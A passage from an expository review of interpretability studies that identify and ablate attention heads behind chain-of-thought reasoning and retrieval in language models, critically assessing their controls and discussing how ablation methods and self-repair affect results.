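They split the task into deciding which statement to use next, copying a statement, and inferring something new, such as that Fae is a blick. For each subtask, they then removed heads to find out which ones it needed. The three sets of heads overlapped heavily.

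This overlap is close to the opposite of a double dissociation. Each subtask requires information from an earlier statement at the place where the model is writing, so a head that moves such information would matter in all three. But Dutta and colleagues found that the heads' roles differ by depth. Heads that move information between related terms are in the first half of the model's layers, and heads that write the answer are in the second half. The work may therefore be divided more by what happens to the internal vectors than by the kind of step.

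### Finding heads that carry a chain of thought

Dutta and colleagues compared the steps of a chain of thought with one another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) instead compared reasoning with and without a chain of thought. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 336 heads in 24 layers, and 32 problems from SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic word problems.

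Each prompt began with one solved example, which either showed its working or gave only the answer. Showing the working led the model to write a chain of thought. Both versions put "The answer is" just before the number, so the experimenters could compare the two runs at the same point.

Ordinary activation patching copies a head's output at one chosen position. A chain of thought has dozens of positions, and a head might do something useful at any of them. Dura and colleagues therefore went through them all:

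1. The model writes a chain of thought, and the experimenters save the output of every head at every token.
2. They run the direct-answer prompt up to "The answer is".
3. At that point, they replace one head's output with the output it had at one token of the chain of thought.
4. They record how the prediction changes, and repeat the test for every other combination of head and token.

A chain of thought of 40 tokens would take 40 × 336 = 13,440 runs.

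They measured the change in two ways. One was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the patched prediction differs from the prediction after a chain of thought. It is 0 if the two are identical and about 0.69 at most. The other was based on the margin $M$, the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any other token:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{chain}}-M_{\text{direct}}}$$

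Suppose the margin is −1 when the model answers directly and 3 after a chain of thought. If patching raises it to 1, the recovery is 0.5.

Results for single tokens were noisy, so the researchers averaged them over tokens of the same part of speech, such as numbers or plural nouns. They took the top three heads for each part of speech and merged them into one list per problem. The lists based on divergence had 7 to 22 heads, with an average of 12, or 3.6% of the model's heads.

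Patching any single head did not move the prediction much towards the one made after a chain of thought. Patching all the heads on a list together lowered the average divergence between the two predictions from 0.387 to 0.242, whereas inserting random vectors instead raised it to 0.402. Outputs saved from a different problem also lowered the divergence, but by less, so these heads must carry some information besides the numbers and names in the current problem.

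### Removing those heads

Patching showed that the heads carry useful information. To test whether the model needs them, Dura and colleagues zero-ablated the heads listed for each problem while the model worked on that problem. They tested the model with a chain of thought, with a direct answer, and with a bare equation such as "28.0 − 15.0 =". The table gives the results for lists based on divergence. The paper's percentages all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 32.

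| Heads removed | Chain of thought | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 (65.63%) | 10 (31.25%) | 11 (34.38%) |
| The selected heads | 0 (0.00%) | 4 (12.50%) | 3 (9.38%) |
| As many heads at random | 12 (37.50%) | 5 (15.63%) | 11 (34.38%) |
| Heads selected with random vectors | 4 (12.50%) | 2 (6.25%) | 6 (18.75%) |

Using a chain of thought, the model answered 21 problems correctly. Removing the selected heads eliminated all 21 correct answers, but removing random heads eliminated 9, so only 12 of the lost answers count as evidence about the selected heads. That difference is still too large to attribute to chance.

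The selected heads are not specific to chains of thought. On bare equations, removing them made the model fail 8 of the 11 it had solved, while removing random heads made it fail none. Without the selected heads, the model completed "28.0 − 15.0 =" with 28.0. A model that can't subtract will also fail at problems that involve subtraction, with or without written steps. When the model answered problems directly, removing the selected heads made it fail only one more problem than removing random heads, so that test doesn't show an effect specific to the selected heads.

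The bottom row is the hardest to reconcile with the conclusion. For this control, the researchers patched in random vectors and kept the heads that happened to give the best-looking results. These heads have no particular connection to chains of thought, although Dura and colleagues note that the method may favour heads sensitive to any disturbance. Removing them left only 4 correct answers, nearly as few as removing the selected heads did.

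Removing either kind of list did similar damage, though the two shared only about 2 heads out of 12 on average. About 70% of the selected heads and 64% of those chosen with random vectors were in the middle third of the layers, compared with 33% expected from a random draw. Part of the gap between the selected heads and randomly drawn heads may therefore come from depth. A comparison with random heads from the same layers as the selected ones would show how much.

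The random control may also be too weak. According to the paper's pseudocode, the experimenters drew new random heads for every token of the chain of thought, so no single head was removed the whole time. The selected heads, by contrast, all came from the list for that problem.

Each problem had its own list of heads, so the experiment did not find one small set on which the model's reasoning depends. Together, the 32 lists contained 94 different heads, 28% of those in the model. The most common, head 10 of layer 14, appeared in 21 lists. The researchers also chose and tested the heads on the same problems. Removing the dozen most common heads while the model solves new problems would better test whether a few per cent of the heads support its chains of thought in general.

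### What goes wrong in the written steps

The paper includes three chains of thought from the model without the selected heads. We can match each one to an operation in the problem about rolls.

| Problem | What the damaged model wrote | Operation that seems to have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles of 4 square feet for a room of 2 by 12 feet | Worked out 24 again and again, and never gave an answer | Carrying a result forward |
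| Planks that take 3 nails each, with 11 nails in all and 8 used elsewhere | Shared 24 planks among 6 friends, using numbers from the solved example about cookies | Finding the facts |
| A Ferris wheel with 18 seats for 15 people each, 10 of them broken | Subtracted 10 from 18 and got 5, then made further mistakes | Combining two facts |

With random heads removed, the model solved the first and third problems. It wrote a complete solution to the problem about planks but got the wrong answer.

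Three examples can't show how common each error is, but they suggest that the selected heads have several functions. The tiles example also points to a simpler problem, since the model never reached the words "The answer is". In the direct-answer test, the prompt already contained those words, so the model only had to supply a number. This may be why the damaged model solved 4 problems directly and none with a chain of thought, although the intact model does twice as well when it writes out its steps. Some answers may therefore have been lost because the model failed to stop. Researchers could test this by cutting off the damaged model after its calculations, adding "The answer is", and letting it complete the sentence.

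### Heads that combine information and heads that preserve it

Dura and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how each head's activity relates to that of the other heads while the model reasons.

For every token that the model writes, they record one number per head, the length of its output vector. Each head then has a series of numbers that rises and falls over the solution. For every pair of heads, they measure how much the two current numbers reveal about the next two, and separate two kinds of information:

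- *Shared* information is available from either head alone. Two thermometers in the same room provide mostly shared information about its temperature.
- *Joint* information is available only from both heads together. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you guess whether the lamp is on, but knowing both settles it.

If shared information at one token is still shared at the next, it adds to the pair's preservation score $S_{\text{pres}}$. If joint information is still joint at the next token, it adds to the composition score $S_{\text{comp}}$. In a model with $N$ heads, head $i$ gets the average difference over all its pairs:

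$$S(h_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(S_{\text{comp}}(h_i,h_j)-S_{\text{pres}}(h_i,h_j)\Big)$$

Heads with high scores are combining heads, and those with low scores are preserving heads. The scores come from written solutions to just ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

A head counts as "combining" if its activity has a certain statistical relation to that of other heads, which doesn't establish whether it combines facts. The length of an output vector doesn't reveal what the head wrote. A head that reads the 24 in the problem about rolls and another that reads the 9 might both write vectors of ordinary length, and the score would then not reflect the subtraction at all.

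Removing heads at least tests whether the model needs them. Zhang and colleagues excluded the first and last layers from the test and removed more and more heads in three orders. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they removed combining heads first, more slowly when they removed heads at random, and slowest when they removed preserving heads first. They report the same trend in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Across models, they report that removing combining heads consistently did more damage than removing preserving heads, and typically more than removing random ones.

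Testing both ends of the ranking makes this evidence stronger. If the ranking were unrelated to the task, removing heads from either end would do about as much harm as removing them in random order. Since removing them from one end does more harm than random removal and from the other end less, the score must be related to something the model needs for these problems.

Depth alone could explain this. Combining heads are concentrated in the middle layers and preserving heads in the outer ones, so the three removal orders also differ in which layers they damage first. The middle layers also contain heads that other abilities need, including many concept induction heads and the heads most specific to translation in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing many middle-layer heads would therefore probably harm translation as well as arithmetic. Ranking heads within each layer would separate the effect of the score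 from that of depth.

Zhang and colleagues also studied what the middle layers represent. They gave models word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the rule ABBA. They trained a simple classifier on one set of words to recognise the rule from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on another set. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier worked best in the middle layers, where the word the model had just read was also harder to identify. The middle layers therefore seem to represent the pattern separately from the words, which is useful for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues didn't remove heads in this analysis, so it doesn't show that the combining heads in those layers produce the representation.

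In another test, they skipped one layer while the model read the question, then restored it while the model wrote its answer. Skipping a middle layer changed the later processing more than skipping an outer one. So some of the work that a chain of thought depends on happens before the model writes the first step. Dura and colleagues selected heads for what they do during the written steps, so their selection may leave out heads that do this earlier work.

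### Heads that attend to plans

A solution to a word problem takes a few sentences, but reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought, may write hundreds. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. They collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

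To find out which sentences matter, they had the model write the rest of the solution 100 times with a given sentence kept, and 100 times from the point just before it. They then compared the final answers, counting solutions from the second set only if they replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than sentences that performed a calculation. A calculation is often necessary, but an earlier plan may already have determined that the model would do it.

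One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first worked towards 20, because there are five digits and each stands for four binary digits. The right answer is 19, since the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero drops out. The multiplication is correct, so to reach 19 the model needs a sentence that questions the plan and must then use that sentence in later steps.

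Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that keep returning to such sentences. For each head, they calculated the average attention $v_j$ that sentence $j$ receives from all sentences at least four places later. They then measured how unevenly the head spreads its attention over the $n$ sentences, using a statistic called kurtosis:

$$\kappa_h=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j-\bar v)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j-\bar v)^2\Big)^2}$$

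Here $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_j$. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme values have a large effect. A head that divides its attention equally among half of 100 sentences and ignores the rest has a kurtosis of 1, while a head that gives all its attention to a single sentence has a kurtosis of 98. Heads with high kurtosis are called *receiver heads*.

To some extent, the same heads act as receiver heads whatever the problem. A head's kurtosis on one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs. But the average was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so the sentences that receiver heads attend to most are partly those that heads attend to most in general.

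Receiver heads attended most to sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to calculations. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. This fits the idea that a long chain of thought depends on looking back at a few guiding sentences, but the correlation between the attention a sentence gets from receiver heads and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22. Receiver heads are also more common in later layers, so if the random heads came from the whole model, the difference in accuracy may be partly due to depth. A head that attends to a plan during a long solution may also do something quite different in other texts, and removing it would disrupt that too.

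Bogdan and colleagues also compared the model with Qwen-14B, which didn't have the extra training in reasoning. Attention in the reasoning model's receiver heads seemed narrower. The training may therefore strengthen these heads, although the comparison doesn't show that narrower attention makes the model reason better.

### When removing heads raises a score

Removing heads can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. *Thinking Sparks* (2025) removed heads from Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without an extended chain of thought. With this "thinking" mode off, the removal raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 30.0% to 36.6%, but lowered its score on the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) from 67.4% to 61.4%.

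These scores are weak evidence that the removed heads help with easier problems and get in the way on harder ones, because the differences amount to only a few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so if these are scores from single runs, the model solved two more after the removal (11, up from 9). The AMC scores fit a set of 83 problems, of which the model solved five fewer after the removal (51, down from 56).

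Changes this small can easily happen by chance. The evidence from AIME is strongest if the model gained two problems and lost none. Even then, if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, both would go in the same direction half the time. Five changes on AMC would all go in the same direction one time in 16, and the evidence is weaker if the model gained some AMC problems and lost even more. A model that picks its words with some randomness can also solve two more or two fewer problems when it takes the same test again.

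The scores would be more convincing if the model attempted each problem many times, with and without the heads, and if removing random heads instead didn't produce similar changes. Repeated runs would reduce the noise from randomly sampling words, but 30 problems would still be a small sample of hard mathematics, and only a larger set would fix that.

### Which other abilities did researchers test?

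Feucht and colleagues tested token and concept induction heads on copying tasks that required different abilities, so removing heads could impair performance on one task but not another. The reasoning experiments used much less varied tasks. Dutta and colleagues compared copying with deciding and inferring, but all three were parts of the same puzzles. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of removing combining and preserving heads only on GSM8K, and both scores from *Thinking Sparks* come from mathematics competitions. The comparison between removing receiver heads and removing random heads measured the accuracy of the model's reasoning.

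Dura and colleagues ran the most extensive test, checking direct answers and bare equations after removing the same heads. Both formats still involve arithmetic, and the intact model solved only about a third of the problems in either one, which left little room for scores to fall. Neither format tested whether the model had lost its general knowledge or its command of grammar. The comparison did show that the heads serve more than the chain of thought, so Dura and colleagues don't describe them as a circuit for reasoning alone. They think the heads also help the model keep the solved example apart from the new problem, connect the answer to the right quantity, and write numbers.

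## Does reasoning fail because the model can no longer look back?

To work out how many rolls Ines has left, a model has to retrieve the 24 from its earlier step and the 9 from the problem, then subtract. If removing heads makes the answer wrong, the model may have lost the ability to combine the two numbers, or it may still be able to subtract but have lost access to one of them. In the second case, the removed heads are used for copying, and reasoning suffers because it depends on copying.

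Heads selected on reasoning tasks could be fetching earlier text or doing the reasoning itself. Retrieval heads make a better test because researchers select them only for fetching text.

### Removing retrieval heads during a chain of thought

Wu and colleagues removed the top 50 or 100 retrieval heads from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, about 5% or 10% of its attention heads. They then tested the model on GSM8K (math word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MuSiQue (questions that require facts from several paragraphs), having it answer either directly or through a chain of thought.

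The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU in per cent. The scores come from labels on the paper's bar charts and are matched to conditions by the order of the bars.

| Test | Intact | 50 retrieval heads removed | 100 retrieval heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
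| MMLU, chain of thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, direct answer | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on retrieval heads because each step refers back to earlier information, while direct answers rely mainly on knowledge stored in the model.

Removing the top 100 retrieval heads lowered the model's GSM8K score by 43 points, but removing 100 random heads also lowered it by 24. About 19 points of the loss are therefore specific to retrieval heads. Removing 100 random heads had barely lowered the model's score on questions about news articles. GSM8K is probably more sensitive to random removals because a single wrong step can spoil a whole written solution.

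The MuSiQue results don't clearly support the conclusion, because neither format shows a large drop. The five chain-of-thought scores are all between 9.3 and 14.2 F1, and the five direct-answer scores are all between 12.5 and 17.2.

### Could the direct answers have fallen?

The intact model solved only 2.5% of GSM8K problems directly, so even a removal that completely destroyed its arithmetic would have lowered the score by just 2.5 points.

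MMLU is more informative. The intact model scored 57.0% when answering directly, 32 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Removing the top 100 retrieval heads lowered that score by 3 points, about as much as removing 100 random heads. Evidently the damaged model still had its knowledge and could still read a short question with its options. Yet when it wrote out its reasoning on the same test, it did no better than guessing. Something failed between reading the question and giving the answer, which is consistent with the model losing track of the question as the text grew. MMLU is an odd test of reasoning, though, since a chain of thought lowered even the intact model's score to 43.6%.

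Direct answers also need retrieval heads when they depend on the supplied text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, models had to say how many records of a certain kind a passage contained, without writing anything first. Removing 32 retrieval heads from Qwen3-8B as it gave its answer changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. In the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, removing six retrieval heads changed the count by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads.

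Whether reasoning fails seems to depend on how much the model must take from the text, and a chain of thought increases that amount. This favours the idea that the model has lost access to information, but it doesn't rule out damage to its ability to combine that information as well.

### What the damaged model wrote

Wu and colleagues show two solutions that the model wrote with its top 100 retrieval heads removed, and attribute the errors to the model missing information from the question. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model first wrote that he runs three times a week, but then calculated the distance for six sessions of one sprint each. It multiplied correctly and got 360 metres instead of 540. The model seems to have failed to look back at both the question and its own first step.

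The other solution is less clear. Mishka buys three pairs of shorts at $16.50, three pairs of pants at $22.50 and three pairs of shoes at $42. The model left out the shoes and shortened $22.50 to $22, which again suggests that it failed to retrieve information from the question. But it also wrote that 3 × 16.5 is 59.10 instead of 49.50, even though it had copied the numbers correctly. The intact model may make arithmetic errors too, so a count of each kind of error, with and without the heads, would be more useful than examples.

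### Questions that join several facts

Further evidence comes from LOCOS, which selects heads by how much they raise the right answer's score when they read the relevant passage. Gema and colleagues chose heads on NoLiMa, where each question depends on one passage, and then tested the effect of removing them on two benchmarks that require several facts, MuSiQue and BABILong. BABILong scatters a simple story through a long text. For example, if Daniel grabs the football and later goes to the kitchen, the model has to connect the two events to say where the football is. Many other sentences mention people and places, so copying a location that appears near "Daniel" isn't enough.

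| Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Intact | Top 50 LOCOS heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| BABILong | 0.62 | 0.20 |

Removing 50 random heads left both scores within 0.05 of the intact model's. Across six models and these two benchmarks, random removals stayed within that margin in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of the 12. On MuSiQue, removing heads chosen for literal copying lowered scores more than removing LOCOS heads did in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, removing literal-copying heads slightly raised the scores of three models.

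Losing access to earlier text is enough to explain the results for Qwen3-8B. Removing the same heads reduced its NoLiMa score to zero, and a model that can't use one passage will also fail when it needs several, however well it combines facts. The removal method also supports this explanation, because a head with an average query can no longer select which earlier text to attend to.

Even so, choosing where to look partly involves combining facts. To locate the football, the model must first find that Daniel has it, then use that result to search for where Daniel went next. A head that performs the second search both retrieves a fact and links it to the first.

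Gema and colleagues also report that arithmetic stayed at its original level, but their test doesn't show whether multi-step reasoning survived. It consisted of questions such as "What is 47 + 23?", with both numbers side by side and only one operation to perform. A model could answer these correctly and still be unable to use the 70 in another calculation.

### Intact models fail in both ways

Both kinds of failure also occur when no heads are removed. In their work on query-focused heads, Zhang and colleagues used a model's own attention heads to find the passages needed to answer a question, then gave the model only those passages. They selected the heads using questions that need one piece of evidence, but the heads also worked on questions that need several.

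Llama-3.2-3B answered 28.1% of such questions correctly when given a complete chat history and 48.6% when given only ten selected passages, so much of its difficulty came from finding the evidence.

Selecting passages didn't help on a test of claims about whole books. The same model scored 25.2% with the full book and 24.4% with five selected passages, although the selection found 94.6% of the relevant ones. Llama-3.1-70B, using its own heads to select passages, found 98.2% and scored 74.1%. Chapters are long, so the smaller model may still have missed details within them, but Zhang and colleagues also suspect that small models are limited more by how well they use evidence than by how well they find it.

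Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, tried to strengthen retrieval. At each token, their method runs the model with and without its retrieval heads and combines the two predictions:

$$\log p(y)=(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{intact}}(y)-\alpha\log p_{\text{removed}}(y)+\text{constant}$$

The method makes a word more probable if removing the heads makes it less likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. It improved accuracy on MuSiQue when used with a chain of thought. Some of an intact model's errors on MuSiQue probably occur because it retrieves information from earlier text too weakly, but the method would also strengthen anything else the heads contribute.

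### Crossing the number of steps with distance

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying how many facts a question needs and how far away they are. Suppose a text contains these sentences, among similar ones about other people:

- Ada's key is with Bo.
- Bo works at the Harbour Office.
- The Harbour Office is on Quay Street.

"On which street is the Harbour Office?" takes one reasoning step, while "On which street does the person with Ada's key work?" takes three. Both questions have the same answer, so writing it is equally hard. In the adjacent condition, several thousand tokens of filler come first, then the facts, then the question. In the far condition, the filler comes between the facts and the question.

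Using one text for both questions also avoids a problem described in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026): longer chains of reasoning usually come with longer inputs and more intermediate results to track. The paper suggests that this increases competition between heads that favour right answers and heads that favour wrong ones, so extra steps could cause errors even if each fact were easy to find and combine.

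The scores below are invented. They show the accuracy you would expect after removing heads, depending on what the model has lost.

| Steps and position of the facts (invented data) | Intact | Combining lost | Distant fetching lost | All fetching impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, adjacent | 98 | 97 | 97 | 50 |
| One step, far | 96 | 94 | 50 | 50 |
| Three steps, adjacent | 90 | 25 | 88 | 12 |
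| Three steps, far | 85 | 22 | 12 | 12 |

Results in the last row don't distinguish between the explanations, because accuracy collapses in every case. Long multi-fact tests such as MuSiQue and BABILong belong in that row. If the model can no longer combine facts, it fails three-step questions at both distances but still answers one-step questions. If it can no longer retrieve distant facts, moving the facts next to the question restores accuracy on both kinds of question.

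The last column is needed because removing retrieval heads also stops copying in short texts, so moving the facts closer might not help even if the model could still combine them. Limiting the heads to recent text instead of removing them would isolate the effect of losing access to distant facts. But the heads would still work normally when the facts are adjacent, so this wouldn't test whether they are also needed to combine facts. The experiment therefore needs both interventions.

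Retrieval errors that compound across steps could also look like a failure to combine information. If removing heads lowers retrieval accuracy to 80% per step, and steps fail independently, all three steps succeed only $0.8^3 = 51\%$ of the time. A fall from 90% to 51% on three-step questions could then be due to retrieval alone. Only a score clearly below what the one-step results predict would be evidence that the model had also become worse at combining what it retrieves.

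The intact model must also do well enough on three-step questions that removing heads can lower its score. *ImplicitHop* (2026) shows that this is possible without a chain of thought, at least for some large models. Versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered questions of up to three steps with at least 94% accuracy when the prompt gave the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains. At six steps, Kimi's accuracy was 29% and the other two fell to chance. Accuracy also depended on the material, since the same three models could name a point two links away in an artificial network only 9% to 40% of the time. Smaller models may need to write out their steps, which would at least let experimenters check whether each error began with a wrong fact or a wrong conclusion.

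### How close existing studies come

None of the removal experiments discussed so far fills all four rows for one model and one set of heads. Gema and colleagues come close with the LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B. Their arithmetic test has one step and adjacent numbers, NoLiMa has one relevant passage in a long text, and MuSiQue and BABILong have several scattered facts, but none of their tests has several steps and adjacent facts. GSM8K would fit there, but Wu and colleagues used it with another model and other heads. Their result, a fall to 2.0%, could also mean that the model failed either to combine facts or to fetch them from nearby.

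The counting study varied both factors more systematically. It tested models on 1 to 20 records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. When a model lists the records before counting them, each one requires a separate search. If a search fails with probability $\gamma_L$ in a text of length $L$, the chance of counting all $N$ records correctly is roughly

$$(1-\gamma_L)^N$$

With a chain of thought, Gemma-4-E4B counted five records correctly every time at 1,000 tokens but only 43.3% of the time at 20,000. By this formula, a failure rate of about 15% per record would be enough to cause this drop.

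These accuracy figures come from intact models, and the study's main removal tests used texts of about 10,000 tokens, so neither shows how the effect of removing heads changes with distance. Counting is also simpler than answering the questions about Ada's key. The model looks for the same kind of record each time and adds one, so it could count correctly without being able to use one fact to find the next.

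## How far do the results depend on how heads are removed?

Experiments differ in how they disable heads. Lasnier and colleagues replaced them with zeros in their translation study, and Feucht and colleagues replaced them with averages over random documents. Gema and colleagues left the heads running but gave them an average query. The choice affects how large the loss looks, because an unsuitable substitute does damage of its own and makes the heads seem more important than they are. Later parts of the model may also compensate for the missing heads, which hides some of their importance.

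### Damage from the substitute

Suppose a model has to choose between answers A and B, and each is right for half the test texts. One head writes the number 10.5 when A is right and 9.5 when B is right. A later layer has learned to subtract 10 from this number and add the result to the logit difference, which is A's logit minus B's. Other heads add 2 to the difference when A is right and subtract 2 when B is right. The table shows how far the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's.

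| Head's output (invented data) | Margin when A is right | Margin when B is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (10.5 or 9.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 0 | −8 | 12 | 50% |
| 6, the average over unrelated texts | −2 | 6 | 50% |
| 10, the average over the test texts | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| The output from another test text | 1.5 or 2.5 | 1.5 or 2.5 | 100% |

The head supplies only 0.5 of the normal margin, and the model can answer every question without that contribution. But zero ablation makes the model choose B every time, because the later layer computes 0 − 10, which is far outside the range of values that occurred in training. Replacing the head's output with its average over unrelated texts has the same effect. An experimenter who saw accuracy fall to chance would wrongly conclude that the model needs this head to tell A from B. A random-head control corrects this mistake only if the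 random heads have constants of about the same size.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information *deletion* and the misleading effect of the substitute *spoofing*. Spoofing can make the model process one text as if it were another, or give later layers a combination of signals that no training text produced.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put a number on how far a substitute departs from normal. They take two texts that differ only in the property of interest. If $m$ is the midpoint of a component's outputs on the two texts, $\Delta$ is its output on the other text minus its output on the current one, and $v$ is the value inserted, the dose is

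$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, a dose of 0 removes it, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the signal from the other text. In the example above, inserting 0 gives a dose of −20 when A is right and +20 when B is right. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found that zero ablation of important neurons gave a different dose for every pair of texts. Mean ablation gave a dose near 0 on average, but a large dose for pairs whose outputs barely differed.

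### Comparing four substitutes

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen text. The head does produce such values, so the replacement keeps any large constant part of the output. But it also carries information from the other text, so if the head copies names, later layers may receive a name that isn't in the prompt.

Li and Janson propose a fourth method, *optimal ablation*, which inserts whichever constant does the least damage:

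$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\,h\leftarrow a),\,f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $f(x;\,h\leftarrow a)$ is the prediction when the output of head $h$ is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two differ. The search for $a^*$ uses gradient descent, starting from the average.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can't do less damage on average than optimal ablation, which replaces a head's output with the least damaging constant, $a^*$. Zero and the mean are also constants, and each value that resampling inserts does at least as much damage on average as $a^*$. All four methods remove all the information the head carried about the current text, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

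They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, an old model with 144 heads, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The first row of the table compares the damage from optimal ablation with that from each method. The second gives each method's rank correlation with a more careful test, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

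| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with patching from a matched sentence | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |

For the median component, at least 89% of the damage under zero ablation came from the zeros themselves, compared with at least 67% from the replacement values under mean ablation and 82% under resampling. The true shares may be higher, because even the best constant may slightly disrupt later layers. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from the matched test, so it can affect both which heads researchers select and how much damage they report. These figures cover one narrow task in a small model, and they include the blocks that process each position separately as well as the attention heads.

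Replacing a head's output with a constant that disturbs the model little can also hide the head's contribution. If every test prompt is a request for French, a language head's average output over those prompts still contains that request. Lasnier and colleagues found that such averages were enough to make a model translate. Mean ablation over these prompts would leave the request in place, and optimal ablation could find a constant that supplies it, so the head would look unimportant even if translation depends on it. An average over prompts for many languages would remove the request for French but might keep the request to translate.

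The name of a removal method doesn't always show what replaces the head's normal output. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, uses "mean-ablate" to describe making a head attend equally to the current position and every earlier one, so the head's output still varies with the text.

### Self-repair

The rest of the model can also hide a removed head's importance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. For example, the model had to name Honus Wagner's sport, baseball. For each attention layer, they calculated the *direct effect*, how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. They then resample-ablated the whole layer and measured how far the logit fell.

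For most layers, removal lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though it should lower it by at least that much, since it may also disrupt later layers. For example, removing layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some later processing blocks normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, and they lowered it less after a removal. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

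This is probably the 70% that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. That figure is for removing whole attention layers, so it may not apply to single heads. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was an earlier explanation of self-repair, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and used ordinary text from the models' training data. They define

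$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the removal. Therefore, no single correction factor can turn a measured loss into a head's true importance.

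Some heads in the last attention layer also showed self-repair, although no later head or processing block could respond. The cause was the model's final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller scale $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

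$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head had contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss, without any other component compensating for the head. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers.

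Zero ablation can reduce the norm of the residual stream especially sharply. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. So zero ablation can understate a head's importance as well as overstate it.

Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that self-repair doesn't seem to occur when token induction heads or the earlier heads they rely on are removed. If that holds generally, self-repair should be less of a problem for experiments on exact copying than for those on other abilities.

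### Heads that can stand in for each other

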